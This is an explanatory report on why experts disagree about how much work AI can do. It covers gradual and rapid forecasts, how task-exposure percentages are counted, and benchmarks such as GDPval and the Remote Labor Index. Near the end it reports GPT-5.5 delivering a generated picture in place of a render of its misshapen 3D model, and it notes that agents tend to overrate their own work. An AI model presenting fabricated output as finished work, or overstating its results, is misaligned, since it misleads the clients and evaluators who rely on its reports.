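# Why experts disagree about how much work AI can do now: automated tasks, complete professional work and long-term forecasts

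## What the two sides claim

Economists, computer scientists and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much human work AI can take over, and how soon. The systems they discuss are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write, calculate, produce computer code and operate other software. Some specialists think these systems already do a large share of the tasks in office jobs and could leave a tenth or more of the workforce unemployed within a few years. Others think the systems still cannot deliver finished work that an employer could use as it stands, or that firms will need decades to reorganise around them. Both groups cite real measurements, but much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things and making predictions about different years.

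A task is a bounded piece of work with a definable output, such as drafting one memo. A job is a bundle of tasks plus the work of choosing them, ordering them and combining the results. Automation means that AI does a task in a person's place. Augmentation means that a person does the task faster or better with AI's help. One job can contain both. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, by economists at the AI company Anthropic, sorts a nurse's tasks into those AI leaves unchanged, those it augments, those it automates and new ones it creates. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet, without a person directing each step. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems.

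### Three statements about one job

People on both sides often slide between three statements:

1. AI can now do many separate tasks to an acceptable standard (the task claim).
2. AI can now deliver complete, coherent work that a client or employer would accept without a person repairing it (the professional-work claim).
3. AI will transform work by some later date (a forecast, which means little until somebody names the year).

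An invented example shows how much the claims differ. An analyst at an investment firm has a week to advise whether the firm should buy a chain of twelve veterinary clinics. She has ten tasks: extracting three years of accounts from PDF files, cleaning the figures, building a spreadsheet model, summarising two industry reports, listing the prices of comparable sales, drafting questions for the seller, holding a call with the seller, deciding which risks deserve most attention, writing a memo and making slides. Suppose the firm tries an AI system on each task separately, supplying the right inputs each time, and finds the results acceptable for every task except holding the call and deciding on the risks. The task claim is then true of this job, because the system can do 80% of the tasks.

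Now the firm gives an agent the whole assignment. The seller closed one of the clinics in March, but the files mention this only in a footnote to a list of leases. The agent includes the closed clinic's revenue in the model, then repeats the resulting growth rate in the memo and in the headline of the slides. Each piece is competent given its inputs, but the recommendation is wrong. Nobody can use it until a person finds the error and redoes whatever depended on it, so the professional-work claim is false here. The firm may still gain a lot. If the analyst spots the closed clinic in an hour and has the agent run the rest again, she could finish in two days instead of five.

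None of this shows whether the firm will employ analysts in 2031. A later model might take the footnote into account, and the partners might or might not trust it with a purchase of that size. Cheaper analysis might lead them to examine four times as many companies and hire a second analyst, or to examine the same number with half the staff. It would be a mistake to infer from "eight tasks in ten" that eight analysts in ten are redundant, or from one bad recommendation that the job is safe for a generation.

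### The gradual view

In the gradual view, AI automates bounded tasks now but will take decades to transform whole jobs and the economy. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". Their central premise is that researchers invent methods, companies turn those methods into products, and people and firms adopt the products, each at a different speed. Narayanan gives examples in World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*: a large language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who build simple apps with AI are early adopters. In this view, AI affects the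 economy through adoption, so output and employment may barely change for years after a jump in what models can do.

Economists use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology through firms, together with the reorganisation that makes it useful. Electricity is the standard precedent for slow diffusion. Factories needed more than forty years to redesign their floors around it, as Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute.

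The word "normal" is easy to misread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say it does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warn that readers who came round to the view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. The thesis does not depend on weak models, and would still hold if an AI passed every test of professional work, provided that firms still took decades to adopt it.

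Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reaches a similar position by a different argument. In late 2024 he estimated that AI would be ready to take over, or heavily assist, only about 5% of jobs over the following ten years, which fits his calculation that it would raise productivity only slightly. He doubts how much AI will be able to do by about 2034, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor concede much more about the eventual size of the change but dispute its speed, so a reader could accept one argument without the other.

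Narayanan held to his view in a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He called the framework correct unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. He said that people should take this possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also expects future jobs to be radically different from today's. The 2025 essay had rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios outright, so the condition may be a small concession, though his forecast has not changed.

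### The rapid view

According to the rapid view, AI will be able to do most professional work within a few years, and large economic effects will follow soon after. Its most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030.

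Amodei bases his case on how AI differs from earlier machines. According to Tawil's summary of Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people with clear roles, such as operating the machines that had replaced their physical labour. AI has improved within a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once and is quickly losing its present weaknesses. Displaced workers would therefore have little time to find other work and few fields to move into.

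In Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, Anton Korinek, an economist who now works at Anthropic, argues that sufficiently capable machines would learn any new jobs and do them more efficiently than people, leaving people with "nothing to switch to". He is responding to the common view that new technologies prevent mass unemployment by creating new jobs. His argument applies only if developers succeed in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, and he gives no date for when they might.

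Tawil separates the unemployment forecast into three premises, all of which must be true. AI must become able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, employers must prefer it and lay people off, and new jobs must not make up for the losses. If any premise is false at the forecast's date, the forecast is wrong for that date, although a premise that is false in 2028 could become true in 2035.

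Amodei has wavered over the premise about new jobs. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, the *Fortune* editor Lichtenberg (2026) traces the changes. In January 2026 Amodei described AI as a general substitute for human labour and warned of a lasting underclass. In May he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. If AI does 90% of a job, he reasoned, the remaining 10% expands to fill the worker's day, and the worker produces perhaps ten times as much. In June he again argued that significant and lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. The May argument allows for full employment with very capable AI, which the June argument largely rules out.

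Amodei's own economists are more cautious. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and expected none on unemployment over the next year. In September the company published three scenarios for 2030, described in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026). Unemployment hardly changes in the "modest" scenario and reaches 4.6% in the "substantial" one. In the "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost a third of the economy's work and unemployment reaches nearly 12%, which is in the lower part of Amodei's range. Korinek and his colleagues, who modelled the scenarios, left out recessions and advances in robotics, either of which could raise unemployment further.

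The two sides divide roughly by occupation, with people who build AI on one side and people who study labour markets on the other. Transformer opens with this contrast, but there are exceptions: Korinek trained as an economist and is pessimistic about the labour market, Narayanan is a computer scientist, and McCrory works for Amodei.

### Half a point or ten to twenty

Commentators most often contrast Amodei's forecast with one from the bank Goldman Sachs. In August 2025 its economists expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjusted to AI. The two forecasts are very far apart. US unemployment was below 5% in 2025, and Transformer points out that it has stayed above 10% for an extended period only once on record, in the Great Depression.

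Goldman has since revised a different figure, the share of US workers AI could displace. In 2025 its economists estimated this at 6 to 7%. By October 2026 one of them, Joseph Briggs, had raised it to as much as 9%, or one worker in eleven, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. This figure isn't directly comparable with Amodei's range for unemployment, though it is close to the bottom of it. Briggs counts everyone whom AI moves out of a job during the whole transition, which he had earlier estimated would take about a decade, while the unemployment rate counts people without work at one moment. A clerk who loses a job to AI in 2028 and finds another four months later would be included in Briggs's total but would count as unemployed only for those four months.

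In *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, 赵 reports Briggs's estimate that each 1% that technology added to productivity in the past raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points at the peak, and that the effect faded after about two years. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. If that gain came evenly over ten years, each year's 1.5% would add about half a point to unemployment. The effects of successive years would overlap somewhat, so the total at any time might be between half a point and one point. If the whole 15% came at once, the same ratio would add 4.5 to 6 points to the 4.2% unemployment rate of June 2026, bringing it to roughly 9 to 10%, at the edge of Amodei's range.

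This calculation is rough and deserves little weight, because it applies a ratio from small historical changes to a much larger one. Still, it suggests that the speed of automation accounts for much of the difference between the forecasts, since the same total amount of automation is a manageable problem over ten years but a severe one over two.

Goldman's economists have also become more specific about timing. Briggs found that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many in recessions, when firms restructure. In its outlook for 2027, covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, the bank expects one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI displacement starts to matter more. The bank now takes job losses somewhat more seriously, but its forecasts are still far below Amodei's.

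### Three camps and two disputes

Tawil sorts the debate into three camps, because a division into gradual and rapid change leaves out people who expect AI to change work a great deal and are optimistic about it. The alarmed camp expects AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour, which Tawil says will take roughly a decade in one passage and just a few years in another. The patient camp expects displacement and augmentation to take several decades. It doubts that AI can complete long and complex work, that it is reliable enough for important work and that firms can reorganise quickly. The excited camp expects AI to create more work for people than it eliminates.

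Broadly, the alarmed hold the rapid view and the patient hold the gradual one. The excited fit neither label well because they disagree among themselves about what AI will be able to do. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to produce new jobs as they have before. Others, such as the economist David Autor, think a good outcome is possible but depends on how firms and governments use the technology. Many in this second group expect jobs to keep a long tail of tasks that AI handles badly. The patient expect slow change because of such tasks, and this group thinks they would also sustain demand for workers.

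Tawil reduces the disagreement to two disputes. The first, mainly between the alarmed and the patient, is about how fast AI will progress and how much barriers to adoption matter. The second, mainly between the alarmed and the excited, is about how strongly and how quickly AI creates new jobs. A person can change sides in one dispute and keep their position in the other. Amodei did this in May, when he turned to the Jevons paradox but kept his claims about what AI would be able to do.

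The two sides disagree less about the near term. According to Transformer, even Amodei's forecast implies an opening phase of augmentation and partial automation, with fewer entry-level hires, some redundancies and pressure to retrain. Many people who expect slower change accept that some occupations, including customer service, will probably shrink considerably within fifteen years. The main disagreement is about what happens after that. If AI's abilities level off, work can adapt to it as it did to earlier machines. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, objects to treating AI as a single shock of that kind, because its abilities have kept rising and nobody knows their limit.

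The evidence from 2026 is harder to use than either side tends to admit, because a shortage of junior openings in occupations exposed to AI and an unemployment rate that has barely moved are both consistent with either view. Korinek expects it to become clear in the next year or two how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. But according to Brown, he and his colleagues also caution that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs. Their scenarios differ sharply only towards 2030.

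## How the share of automatable tasks is counted

Most figures for the share of work that AI could take on come from exposure studies, which rate whether AI could substantially shorten a task. A high rating does not mean that AI does the task alone, or that anyone uses AI for it. Researchers usually rate written descriptions of tasks, without watching people do the tasks or testing an AI system on them, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers word the question and add up the answers.

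### From a task list to a percentage

Nearly all of these studies start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about a thousand occupations as lists of tasks. People or a language model rate every task against a rubric, a written set of classes with instructions and examples. The researchers average the ratings within each occupation, usually giving some tasks more weight than others, and then use employment statistics to convert the results into numbers of workers.

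Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the rubric that most later studies reuse or adapt. The team, most of them at OpenAI, applied it to 19,265 tasks with the help of human raters and GPT-4, then the company's newest model. Raters judged whether AI would let a worker of average skill do the task in half the time or less, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The rubric has four classes:

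- E0, no exposure: AI does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality. Tasks that need hands or a lot of human contact belong here, such as repairing equipment or giving demonstrations in person.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone halves the time. Examples are translating, editing, summarising a medium-length document and writing code.
- E2, exposure through software: a chatbot alone does not halve the time, but raters can easily imagine software built on it that would, such as a tool that searches a company's own records.
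- E3, exposure through images: AI would shorten the task significantly if it could also view and create images. The researchers merged this class with E2 in their analysis.

The rubric assumes a limited AI system but defines help broadly. Raters had to imagine a chatbot that could take in only 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year unless told, limits that current systems passed long ago. The instructions put prescribing allergy medicine in E2, although a doctor must still make the final decision. They also put negotiating a contract there, on the theory that both sides could write down their positions and let AI resolve the dispute. A task gets the same mark whether AI halves the time it takes or does it entirely, but gets none if AI saves only 40% of the time. The score therefore cannot separate augmentation from automation, and Eloundou and colleagues did not intend it to.

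The totals depend heavily on how much an E2 task counts. With E1 alone, about 15% of tasks were exposed. Counting E2 tasks in full raised the share to 47% on the human ratings and 56% on GPT-4's. The researchers' preferred measure, beta, counts an E2 task as half an E1 task. On that measure, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% had at least half. These became the study's best-known results. On the human ratings, the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed is 3% if E2 tasks count for nothing and 49% if they count in full.

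### How 47% of jobs became 9%

Earlier studies used a much harder test. Frey and Osborne (2013) asked which occupations machines could take over completely. According to a review by Epoch AI, a research group, they asked AI researchers about 70 occupations and fitted a statistical model to the answers, using nine O*NET ratings of skills that were difficult for machines, such as creativity, social intelligence and handling objects. The model produced a score for every other occupation. Frey and Osborne classed occupations that scored above 70% as high-risk, and these held 47% of US jobs.

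This method gives everyone in an occupation the same score, even when their work differs. Arntz and co-authors (2016) instead used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They then used Frey and Osborne's scores to estimate how much each kind of task affects whether a job can be automated. They estimated that only about 9% of jobs across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, were at high risk of automation.

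Suppose bookkeeping scores 80% for automation risk. Rating the occupation as a whole puts all 100 bookkeepers in a sample at high risk. If a survey then shows that 85 of them also advise clients or train colleagues, their individual scores might fall to 65%, leaving only the other 15 above the high-risk cut-off, even though the assessment of bookkeeping software has not changed. Arntz and co-authors also built on the earlier scores, so the drop from 47% to 9% is not evidence that machines were less capable than Frey and Osborne thought. Some of the drop may reflect the different countries studied, but most comes from scoring jobs individually within each occupation and from using a cut-off. Because the cut-off treats a score of 65% like one of 5%, the 9% figure does not show that the other 91% of jobs were safe.

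By coincidence, human raters a decade later also placed 47% of tasks in E1 or E2. These easily confused figures measure different things. Frey and Osborne counted jobs that machines might take over entirely, whereas Eloundou and colleagues counted tasks that AI might help workers do in half the time, often with software that nobody had built yet.

### Who rates the tasks, and what counts

Researchers increasingly use language models to rate tasks, since a model can rate thousands of them cheaply. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but they would have agreed roughly 75% of the time by chance, because both put only about 15% of tasks in that class. The correlation between their ratings was just 0.22. They agreed considerably better when E2 tasks were counted as well.

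Yin, Vu and Persico, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effect on local labour markets, some models' ratings produced a significant negative effect and others a positive but insignificant one.

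The old rubric may partly explain this. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) instead rated tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback), and got average task scores of 29, 30 and 34 out of 100 from three recent models. These scores correlate with the 2023 ratings at more than 0.9, but at only about 0.4 when physical tasks are excluded. Some of that drop is a statistical effect of comparing a narrower range of tasks. Still, much of the apparent agreement between exposure measures seems to be agreement that chatbots cannot do physical work. The measures agree far less about office work, which is the subject of most of the debate about AI.

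*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) is the most thorough test of these choices. It presents an index that anyone can recalculate as AI changes, based on ratings of 18,796 tasks by seven openly available models. The rubric assumes a current agent that can browse the web and use office software. The credit given to E2 tasks affects the results most. On the 2023 ratings, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 50% is 5.5 million if E2 tasks get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half and 74.1 million if they get full credit. The same ratings can therefore put the share of workers anywhere from about 4% to 57%. On the new ratings the range is narrower, from 13.9 to 48.7 million, because the newer models put more tasks in E1 and far fewer in E2. The right amount of credit depends on whether the reader wants to know what AI can do today or what it could do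 once firms have built the necessary tools, so more data about AI cannot determine it.

Other choices also changed the total. Mouchel and colleagues gave the seven models that rated the tasks news reports, research abstracts and facts about each workplace, and told them to base each rating on whatever takes up most of the task's time. These changes cut the count from 69 million to 39 million workers at half credit. Fitting the scores to records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cut it again to 30.1 million. The fitted version is harder to defend as a measure of what AI can do. Only 7.6% of the tasks appeared in the usage data, so the fit favors whichever model gives the lowest ratings. Compared with the 2023 scores, the fitted score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The seven models were also fairly small and were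 rating what larger ones could do, which may have made their ratings too low.

Another approach is to simulate AI help rather than judge its effect from a task description. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) used simulated interactions with a language model to estimate time savings. It counted a task as exposed if AI saved at least a quarter of the time, a lower threshold than the usual half. By that standard, 46.6% of occupations had at least half their tasks exposed, compared with 68.7% when a model applied a rubric. The gap suggests that rating tasks from descriptions tends to overstate what current models can do, although simulated users may not behave like real workers.

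### Hours instead of tasks

A list of tasks doesn't show how long each one takes. Eloundou and colleagues gave "core" tasks twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. O*NET bases this distinction on workers' ratings of relevance and importance. A barber may rate sterilising the scissors as important as cutting hair, but spends far less of the day on it.

O*NET surveys show how often workers do a task, but not how long it takes each time. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate these durations. They had a language model compare pairs of tasks and pick the one that takes longer. They then solved for durations that fitted these comparisons and, when multiplied by the task frequencies, added up to a seven-hour day.

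Weighting tasks by the time they take lowered exposure in most occupations and raised it in the most exposed ones. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks were exposed, but those tasks, mainly records and treatment plans, took up only 16% of their time. For forest and conservation workers, 29% of tasks were exposed, but they took up only about 4% of working time. Exposure for actuaries rose from 37% to 89% because they spend most of the day on a few long analytical tasks. Weighting by time also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 removed were clerical or customer-service jobs, and those added included economists, statisticians and computer programmers.

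These estimates are rough. For 64% of occupations, the researchers had to drop some of the model's rankings before they could find a solution. They checked the rankings against the views of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations and found moderate agreement. The direction of the change for actuaries is more believable than the exact figure of 89%.

### One job, several totals

An invented example shows how much the counting method alone can change the result. A property manager works 40 hours a week on ten tasks. The last column shows whether she could use AI's output without checking or finishing it.

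| Task | Hours a week | Class | AI can finish it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine emails from tenants | 3 | E1 | No |
| Write advertisements for empty flats | 1 | E1 | Yes |
| Write payment reminders and notices | 1 | E1 | No |
| Summarise inspection notes | 1 | E1 | Yes |
| Compare rents for similar flats | 1 | E2 | Yes |
| Prepare monthly accounts for owners | 2 | E2 | No |
| Check applicants' documents | 2 | E2 | No |
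| Show flats to applicants | 12 | E0 | No |
| Inspect flats and meet contractors | 11 | E0 | No |
| Settle disputes with tenants | 6 | E0 | No |

If every task counts equally, seven of the ten are exposed, or 70%. Counting E2 tasks as half lowers this to 55%. The seven tasks take 11 of her 40 hours, so weighting by time gives 27.5%. The three tasks AI can finish alone make up 30% of the list but only 7.5% of her week. A headline could use any of these numbers, even though nobody disagrees about what AI can do for her. If AI halved the time for all seven exposed tasks, she would save five and a half hours a week, which is useful but far less than 70% of her job.

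### Scores for agents

Agents make the counting harder because they can carry the result of one task into the next. Eloundou and colleagues already knew that tasks can depend on each other, and wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if task lists misrepresent how people work.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, tried to score whole workflows. For each task they multiply four numbers, and the sum over all tasks is the occupation's score:

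importance of the task × AI's ability × workflow coverage × expected adoption

Workflow coverage is meant to measure how much of a task an agent can do without handing over to a person. It starts at 1 and falls when certain words appear in the task description. "Negotiate" lowers it by 25%, for example, and "diagnose" by 30%.

This is a weak way to measure a workflow. "Consult with clients" carries no penalty, and a broader word list flagged 25% of tasks instead of 14%. Judges tie with credit analysts for the highest score. The results also depend on the assumed speed of adoption. In the San Francisco area, 2.5% of occupations are at "moderate risk" by 2027 with slow adoption, compared with 87.3% with fast adoption. A more serious problem is that the method still scores tasks one at a time and adds them up. The formula has no term for an early mistake that spoils everything after it, or for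 the time an agent saves by doing several steps in a row. Earlier measures in effect set coverage to 1, so the new factor can only lower a score for a given level of ability.

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that seems more promising. Demirer and co-authors treat a job as a sequence of steps and assume that AI takes over runs of neighbouring ones. An agent can then take on three consecutive automatable steps together, while the same three steps scattered among human ones would each need a handover. Two jobs with identical exposure scores could therefore have quite different prospects. Applying this approach widely would require data on the order in which people do their tasks, which O*NET's lists do not provide.

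### Reading an exposure figure

Exposure studies support the modest claim that AI could speed up many separate tasks, most of them in desk work. Recent ratings fairly consistently place desk work above physical work in exposure, but the exact percentage for a given occupation and the list of the most exposed jobs vary between ratings.

The 80% figure is the share of workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, so an employee with twenty equally weighted tasks counts if AI could help with two. It does not mean that 80% of jobs are at risk. Similarly, "about half of all tasks" does not mean that AI can do half of all work, because most of those tasks needed additional software and many would still need a person. Mouchel and colleagues state that their score is "not the share of an occupation that will be automated". *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) likewise describes beta as "not a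 record of workers completing tasks with AI". An earlier paper by Mouchel's group, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), distinguishes what workers could do with AI from what they are doing with it, and warns that exposure scores go out of date quickly.

A task with a low score may still be affected by AI. Mouchel and colleagues had records of people using Claude for 1,288 tasks, yet their fitted index rated 24% of those tasks as unexposed. Often AI helped with a small part of a task, such as the paperwork, but didn't halve the time the whole task took.

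Policy analysts often overlook these limits. Lund and colleagues found that policy researchers still rely on the 2023 scores to identify which workers need help, and tend to ignore newer measures. Yin, in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, recommends publishing a range of estimates instead of a single number. That seems right, because the same ratings can yield an estimate of 5.5 million exposed workers or 74.1 million.

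Exposure scores do little to settle the dispute between the gradual and rapid views, because Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt AI. To estimate productivity growth from these scores, economists need further assumptions about costs and adoption. Testing the claim that AI can do complete professional work requires giving it whole assignments.

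## How AI performs when asked for finished professional work

In March 2026, two tests comparing AI with human professionals gave very different results. On GDPval, a test from OpenAI, expert judges rated the work of the company's GPT-5.4 model at least as good as a human expert's in 83% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, the best agent so far had produced work at least as good as the freelancer's on 4.17% of projects.

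The scores belong to different models, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 4.17%, but most of the gap must come from differences between the tests. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that created the index with the data company Scale AI, reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that GPT-5.5, a newer model than GPT-5.4, completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects in July 2026, even with better tools.

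### How the two tests work

In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations that typically take an expert several hours each. Experts wrote the tasks and supplied the files needed to do them. AI models and human experts each produced a result, usually a document, a spreadsheet or slides, and a third group of experts compared the two without knowing which came from AI. The comparison took about an hour per question, according to *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, published in One Useful Thing, a newsletter by entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick. Human experts narrowly won the 2025 round. When AI lost, it was mainly because it formatted the work poorly or didn't follow the instructions exactly, and less often because it made factual errors.

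For the freelance test, *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from other sources and removed many that did not suit a test, which left 240 projects in 23 fields. Each includes the client's brief, the accompanying files and the product that the professional delivered. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

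An AI agent receives the brief and the files and works alone until it delivers something. Three judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether it passes. To pass, the AI's version must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and it must be something a reasonable client would accept as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

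| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the instructions and files | An expert in the occupation | The freelancer who did the original project |
| Human working time | Several hours | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 |
| Usual products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, drawings, videos, audio, web applications, reports |
| Judges | Experts who do not know which version is AI's | Trained workers and subject experts who know which version is the freelancer's |
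| Time per judgement | About an hour | About 11 minutes |
| What counts as success | The judge prefers AI's version or calls a tie | AI's version is as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it |

In both tests, a person has already written the instructions and collected the files, so the AI doesn't have to find out what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues also went back to the freelancers when something was missing. Both tests are easier than most jobs in this respect, so the context given to the AI can't explain why one test is so much harder than the other.

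Project length probably doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 matched professionals on only about 4% of freelance projects. Suppose that a project has 17 separate parts and that AI has an 83% chance of matching a professional on each. It would then match on all 17 about 4% of the time (0.83 to the power of 17), which is almost exactly what Opus 4.6 scored. But if this were the reason, AI would fail more often on longer projects, because they would contain more parts. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat, or rose slightly, as human working time increased. Models finished some long jobs in minutes, including coding and digital art, but failed at some that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playing through a video game to test it.

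The mix of trades probably matters most. Mazeika and colleagues observed that earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing, where models already did fairly well, and that real freelance work is much more varied. They therefore included a lot of design, architecture, animation and audio production. GDPval focuses more on the paperwork that many professions share. The two tests agree where they overlap. Even in 2025, the few freelance projects that AI completed included writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts.

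The freelance projects aren't a fair sample of remote work either. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs contact with the client, such as tutoring, or a team, such as project management. They also left out back-end programming (writing the code behind the parts of a web service that users don't see), because judges could not easily examine it on their web platform. AI would probably have scored higher if the projects had included this programming, and lower if they had included work with other people.

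The judges' standards differ as well. GDPval judges say whether they prefer the AI's memo or the human's, but both memos might need more work before a client could use them, or both might be usable already. The 83% preference rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate of acceptance. The freelance judges decide whether the work is acceptable, but they know which version is the professional's, which may count against AI in close cases.

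Mazeika and colleagues found that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because judges usually agree when almost every project fails. Two judges who each approved a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex, and close cases must be much more common by now.

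### From six projects to ninety-nine

In October 2025, Manus, a general-purpose agent from a start-up, had the highest automation rate of six agents, at 2.5% (six of 240 projects). Those six projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus mostly completed cheaper work.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into types of fault, and a single deliverable could have several. Of the AI's deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing parts, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. One agent submitted eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In some sets of architectural images, the house looked different from one view to the next. Floor plans did not match the client's sketch, and some drawings looked like a child's.

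A freelancer would have caught most of these problems by opening the files before sending them. Mazeika and colleagues think many failures happened because agents could not check their own work, especially when checking required looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
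| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

Some sources give the July figure as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. The 16.1% is the share of those 218 that it passed. If Fable 5 had failed every remaining project, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's page now gives 15.8%, which would match 38 passes across all 240 projects.

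The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Its nearest rivals in the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21% each, still about five times the completion rate of the best agent of early 2026.

Better models only partly explain the rise. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding agent, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs for 3D design, video, music and other work. It allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second AI agent as a critic. The critic opens the finished files, compares them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back until it finds no more problems or the budget runs out. The center found the critic especially useful because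 agents tend to overrate their own work.

The center tested new models in a new set-up, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. The budgets also differed, at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. This is a problem for researchers measuring how fast models improve, but not for employers, who can buy the better set-up along with the better model. The price does matter to employers, since a run that used the whole $150 would cost three quarters of what the median freelancer charged, not including the cost of checking the result.

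### Which work improved, and how it still fails

The center hasn't published pass rates by field, but it shows the work three successive models produced for the same assignments. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic images of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier models' and looked right at first glance, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the center called the design unprofessional. For a tree-care company's one-minute animated advertisement, the newer models produced smoother movement that followed the voiceover more closely. They also drew visibly more accurate floor plans from a scanned property plan.

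The center adds that clients would not accept any of these three Fable 5 deliverables as finished work. Much of the improvement up to July therefore didn't raise the automation rate, which counts only work that clients would accept. That may partly explain why the rate then rose so steeply, since a model that gets most of a ring right needs only a modest improvement for the ring to be accepted. It would also mean that the low scores of 2025 hid some progress. Mazeika and colleagues suspected this at the time, and ranked the agents against each other on a scale borrowed from chess. Newer models generally ranked higher, although all of them failed nearly every project.

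GPT-5.5 failed in a more troubling way on a bathroom renovation. It delivered an untextured, misshapen 3D model and an attractive picture, which it had made with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A client who looked only at the picture would have approved a bathroom that did not appear in any drawing.

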